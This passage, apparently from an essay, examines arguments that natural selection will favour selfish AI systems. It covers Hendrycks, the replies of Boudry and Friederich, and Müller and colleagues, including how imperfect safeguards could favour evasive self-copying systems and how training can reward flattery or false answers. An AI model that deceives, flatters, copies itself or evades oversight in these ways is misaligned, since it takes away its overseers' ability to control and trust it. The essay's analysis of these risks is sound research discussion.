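The more serious difficulty for AI is that life is not a closed loop. Sunlight supplies energy, the climate and the continents change, and every organism has to survive in the physical world. A sufficiently detailed simulation of the Earth would presumably reproduce much of this, so open-endedness may not require a physical world, but such a simulation would be vastly larger than any training loop. Digital worlds with only variation, inheritance and selection usually plateau. Evolution is thus good evidence that a huge system in contact with a rich environment can produce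 novelty for billions of years, but weak evidence about what a model of fixed size can produce by training on its own output.

### Whether selection will make AI systems selfish

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues from evolution that competition between companies and countries will favour AI systems that deceive people, seek power and protect themselves. The argument starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed for natural selection: individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three.

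For example, a company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The rival's system has more options and may earn more money, so other companies copy it. Selfish behaviour can spread this way even if no developer wants a selfish system. Hendrycks also expects selection to act quickly, because AI generations can be far shorter than human ones.

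Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced mostly docile animals. The traits that selection favours depend on who or what decides which variants reproduce. But they agree that superintelligent systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could become very dangerous.

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued that even human-controlled breeding of AI is risky. They point out that farmers bred animals for traits that left them easy to control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help the systems escape control (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). Their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026) adds that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

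They also warn that imperfect control favours whatever evades it. Suppose a safeguard deletes 99% of ordinary self-copying systems in each generation but none of a rare evasive kind. If one copy in a million is evasive at first, about half of the survivors are evasive after three generations. This calculation applies only if the systems already reproduce on their own. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, but acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution.

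Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also judged animals by behaviour and appearance, without understanding their genes. He adds that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on deception. The comparison with breeders is reassuring only if selection mistakes stay small, which is less certain with powerful AI. The claim about deception is too strong. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well, and developers tend to keep models that users like, so both processes can favour flattery or convincing false answers if these earn approval.

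Selection by developers and users already gives reason to expect some unwanted traits, especially ones that people mistake for good performance. As long as companies control which models have successors, there is much weaker evidence that this selection will produce a general drive for survival or power.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable criteria for when an AI deployment has become able to evolve. Plausible criteria would be whether a system can copy itself without a person's approval, whether its copies keep the changes it has made, and whether those changes affect how fast it spreads. Meeting them would make a system harder to control but not open-ended. Tierra's programs meet all three, and Standish did not find that their complexity grew.
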